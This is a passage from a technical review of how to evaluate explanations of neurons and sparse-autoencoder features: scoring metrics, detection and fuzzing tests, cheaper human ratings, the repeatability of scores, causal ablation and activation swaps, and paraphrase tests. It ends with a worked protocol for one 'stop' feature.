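| Metric | Too narrow: fits 50 of the 100 firings | Too broad: fits all 100 firings and 100 other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUC | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.995 | 0.50 |
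| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU (inputs that fire and fit, divided by inputs that do either) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

AUC, the measure used earlier for PRISM's descriptions, counts ties as half. It stays close to 1 for the narrow explanation, so a PRISM description can score high even if it covers only a small part of what a neuron does. Accuracy hardly changes in either case. The unit doesn't fire on 99% of inputs, so any explanation that rarely predicts firing is usually right.

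Of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when they calculated it on a mix of the unit's top inputs and random ones. Recall alone also failed. Researchers measure recall when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether a label fits, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score for a unit that fires only on dogs and cats.

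Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. The researchers also recommend testing an explanation on data that was not used to write it.

### Choosing test examples

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. In "detection", a language model uses the explanation to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether the marks are in the right places. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, detection costs an estimated $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

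The lower cost lets them use 200 excerpts per feature. Half of these activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution. Explanations based on top examples often fail to cover a feature's weaker activations, which a test using only strongly activating excerpts would not have revealed.

The other 100 excerpts don't activate the feature, and testing on equal numbers of the two kinds can make precision look much better than it is. If r is the recall, f the share of non-activating texts that the explanation wrongly accepts, and π the share of all texts that activate the feature, then

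precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

If an explanation matches every text that activates the feature (r = 1) and 1% of the texts that don't (f = 1%), its accuracy on a balanced test set is 99.5% and its precision is 99%. But if only one text in 10,000 activates the feature, its precision in ordinary text is about 1%, because there are about a hundred false positives for each true one. A sample of 100 random non-activating excerpts would contain only one false positive on average.

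A better test includes hard negatives, which are excerpts that seem to fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. For the "don't stop" unit, one example would be "the bus stop is closed". Paulo and colleagues say that the selection of non-activating examples still needs improvement.

### Cheaper human ratings

People can judge whether images fit an explanation, but having them judge a whole dataset is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing one explanation of one neuron with three raters per image would cost about $600. The final version of that paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), reduces the cost about 40-fold in two ways.

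The first is importance sampling, which reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. In the 2025 version, a network called SigLIP guesses how well each image fits the explanation. The researchers then choose images with a probability proportional to

|activation × SigLIP's guess|

where both numbers are standardised, plus a small constant so that every image has some chance. This favours the images that affect the correlation most. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each rating by the inverse of the image's chance of selection. An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts only a twentieth as much.

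The second improvement is a statistical model of the raters, which cut the ratings needed per image to about a third. Raters in the 2025 study were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard and one person rates each image, the raters will produce about 87 correct lizard labels and 1,287 false ones.

The model uses Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with the probability that an image fits before anyone has rated it. If that probability is 1% and all three raters say yes, it rises to 75%. If two of the three say yes, it rises to only 6%, although a majority vote would count the image as fitting.

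In the 2025 version, the researchers used these techniques to compare popular methods for explaining neurons in two vision models. Linear Explanations, the weighted sums of concepts that Oikarinen and Weng fit to all of a neuron's activations, gave the best results overall, ahead of recent methods in which a language model describes the images that most activate a neuron. However, Oikarinen and Weng also co-wrote the comparison, and its metric, correlation over all images, suits a method that fits all activations. The result still supports the view that descriptions based only on top images miss much of what neurons do.

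### How repeatable are the scores?

Van der Ben and colleagues compared four corpora and showed that the scores of SAE features change with the text. They also varied the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. They then estimated how much of the variance in scores comes from each choice and how much comes from the type of SAE.

In both Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, the choices in the testing procedure together accounted for more of the variance in each of the four scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores in Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For detection scores in Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for 50% and the type of SAE for 11%, the largest share it had for any score. If two papers test different types of SAE on different corpora, a difference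 between their average scores is therefore weak evidence that one type is better.

When the draw of examples changed, stable differences between features accounted for practically none of the variation in simulation scores, so a feature's score on one draw gave no useful information about its score on the next. When the researchers only reworded the explanations, stable differences accounted for 86% of the variation in Pythia and 93% in Apertus. The simulator therefore responds consistently to an explanation's meaning, and the choice of examples causes most of the noise. Fuzzing scores were less stable after rewording, with shares of only 24% and 27%. Yet fuzzing scores had agreed best with human ratings in the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

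Averaging over several draws makes scores more reliable. If the stable share is ρ for one draw, it is

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

for the average of m independent draws. For detection in Pythia, ρ was 0.18, so a researcher would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. In Apertus, where ρ was 0.07, it would take about 40.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that requires a stable share of at least 0.5. It also requires the highest-scoring features in different runs to overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. The second threshold is very low. If a researcher picks the ten best of 250 features in each of two runs, the runs will share an average of 0.4 features by chance, so they meet this threshold with one feature in common.

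The variance shares are approximate, because they come from small samples of text and a single scoring model.

### Testing causal role

An explanation can predict a unit's activations perfectly even if the rest of the network ignores the unit. OpenAI's researchers therefore also proposed ablation scoring, in which they replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure the effect on the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

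1 − D(simulated activations) / D(mean activation)

D is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities after the replacement, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The score is 1 if the model's output stays the same, and 0 if using the predicted activations changes the output as much as replacing every activation with the neuron's mean. If the neuron hardly affects the output, both values of D are tiny and their ratio means little. Because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, the researchers mostly relied on correlation.

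Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' causal role more directly by swapping activations between prompts. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neurons under study to their activations from the first prompt. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it answers 2024, the swap had no effect.

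They used similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, and it did better only for numbers.

Choosing neurons directly by their activations worked much better. The researchers selected neurons that fired strongly on tokens expressing the concept and weakly on other tokens in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The activations therefore contained useful information that was missing from the written explanations, though this method also had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves.

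The experiment is less informative about individual neurons. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. This could mean that the neuron has no role or that many neurons share the same role, and a different task might reveal an effect. So a failed intervention is evidence against the claim that the model uses the neuron for this task, but not against the claim that the neuron fires on the concept.

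Paulo and colleagues tested explanations of how features affect a model's output. They changed a feature and checked whether another model assigned the explanation a higher probability after seeing the resulting text. Scores on this test had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Some features, like the one that promotes words about reputation, are easier to describe by their effects.

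### Generated texts and paraphrases

Another way to test a label is to generate texts that fit it, as in the *SAEExplainer* example of the Dart language feature. The paper scores explanations from 0 to 100 by how reliably such texts activate the feature. Neuronpedia's default explanations scored between 16 and 38, depending on the model and layer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scored between 19 and 56. The paper's own method scored between 27 and 58, but the researchers had trained it to write explanations that succeed on this kind of test.

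GPT-5 labelled one Llama 3.1 feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't activate it at all. A sentence listing invented film titles containing "Hates" activated it about four times as strongly as the maximum Neuronpedia had recorded. These results refute the label as it stands, but they don't prove that the feature fires only on film titles, because generated texts cover only what their author thought of.

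Generated texts can make a narrow explanation look complete. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, explanations based on generated texts covered only 38% of the corpus excerpts that activate a feature, compared with 71% for explanations based on corpus excerpts, but were better at rejecting excerpts that don't activate it. The paper attributes the difference to a lack of variety in the generated texts.

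A failure to activate a feature isn't conclusive either. For 6.5% of the features in that study, none of 64 generated texts activated the feature. The method failed for 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those related to topics. List and table features may depend on where a token stands in a longer text, which is hard to reproduce in a short one.

Paraphrases test whether a feature responds to meaning or to wording. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (September 2026) measured the share of SAE features active on a text that stay active on a paraphrase. They studied SAEs for GPT-2 that keep only the k strongest features on each input. As they increased the SAE's size from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised k with it, this share fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones.

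When they varied the two settings separately, they found that k caused the decline. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while the SAE's size made little difference. With a higher k, many features lie close to the cutoff. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3.01 and 3.00. If a paraphrase raises the third score to 3.02, the second feature drops out although its own score hasn't changed. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

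A feature that disappears after a paraphrase may still have the right label. Another feature may have outranked it, which checking the original feature's score before the cutoff can reveal. The feature may instead respond to a particular word, in which case it should disappear when that word does. Keeping the word while changing the rest of the sentence can reveal this.

### A protocol for one unit

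A summary can be wrong in several ways, and each way calls for a different test.

| Possible error | Test | Evidence of the error | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Collect or generate texts that fit the label | The unit seldom fires on them | The texts lack context that the unit needs |
| Missing meaning | Sample firings at all strengths from new text | Many of them don't fit the label | The judge misunderstands the label |
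| Effect of the dataset | Repeat the tests on another corpus, with several draws from each | Results differ more between corpora than between draws | The unit really has different uses in different kinds of text |
| No causal role | Change the unit's output on a relevant task | The model's output changes no more than after changes to similar units | Other units compensate, or the task doesn't need the concept |

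None of these tests replaces controls such as random directions for top examples, shuffled inputs for aligned maps, or a second training run for SAE features.

Suppose the 20 excerpts that activate an SAE feature most strongly all contain "stop", so a researcher first labels the feature "the word 'stop'". The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Separate the data.** The researcher sets aside text for testing and decides that any activation above zero counts as firing.
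2. **Measure precision.** Of 100 random occurrences of "stop" in the test text, only 10 activate the feature. These all follow "don't" or "can't", so the researcher narrows the label to "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'". In fresh text, 91 of 100 matching phrases activate the feature, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of about 84% to 95%.
3. **Measure recall.** The researcher takes 100 firings, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution. The label fits 80 of them, and the other 20 are on "stop" after "never" or "won't". The researcher widens the label to "'stop' after a negative word" and repeats both measurements on fresh text. If a second meaning made up 3% of the firings, a sample of 100 would include it at least once in about 95% of cases.
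4. **Change the corpus.** In three draws from news articles, the new label fits 94% to 97% of firings. In three draws from online forums it fits only 68% to 72%, because the feature also fires there on "quit" after a negative word. The researcher adds "quit" to the label and tests it again on new text from both sources.
5. **Test the effect.** The researcher suspects that the feature helps the model predict words such as "until" after "don't stop". Setting the feature to zero lowers the probability of these words by 0.2 percentage points on average, and setting other, equally active features to zero has the same effect. The researcher keeps the description of when the feature fires, but drops the claim about what the model uses it for.
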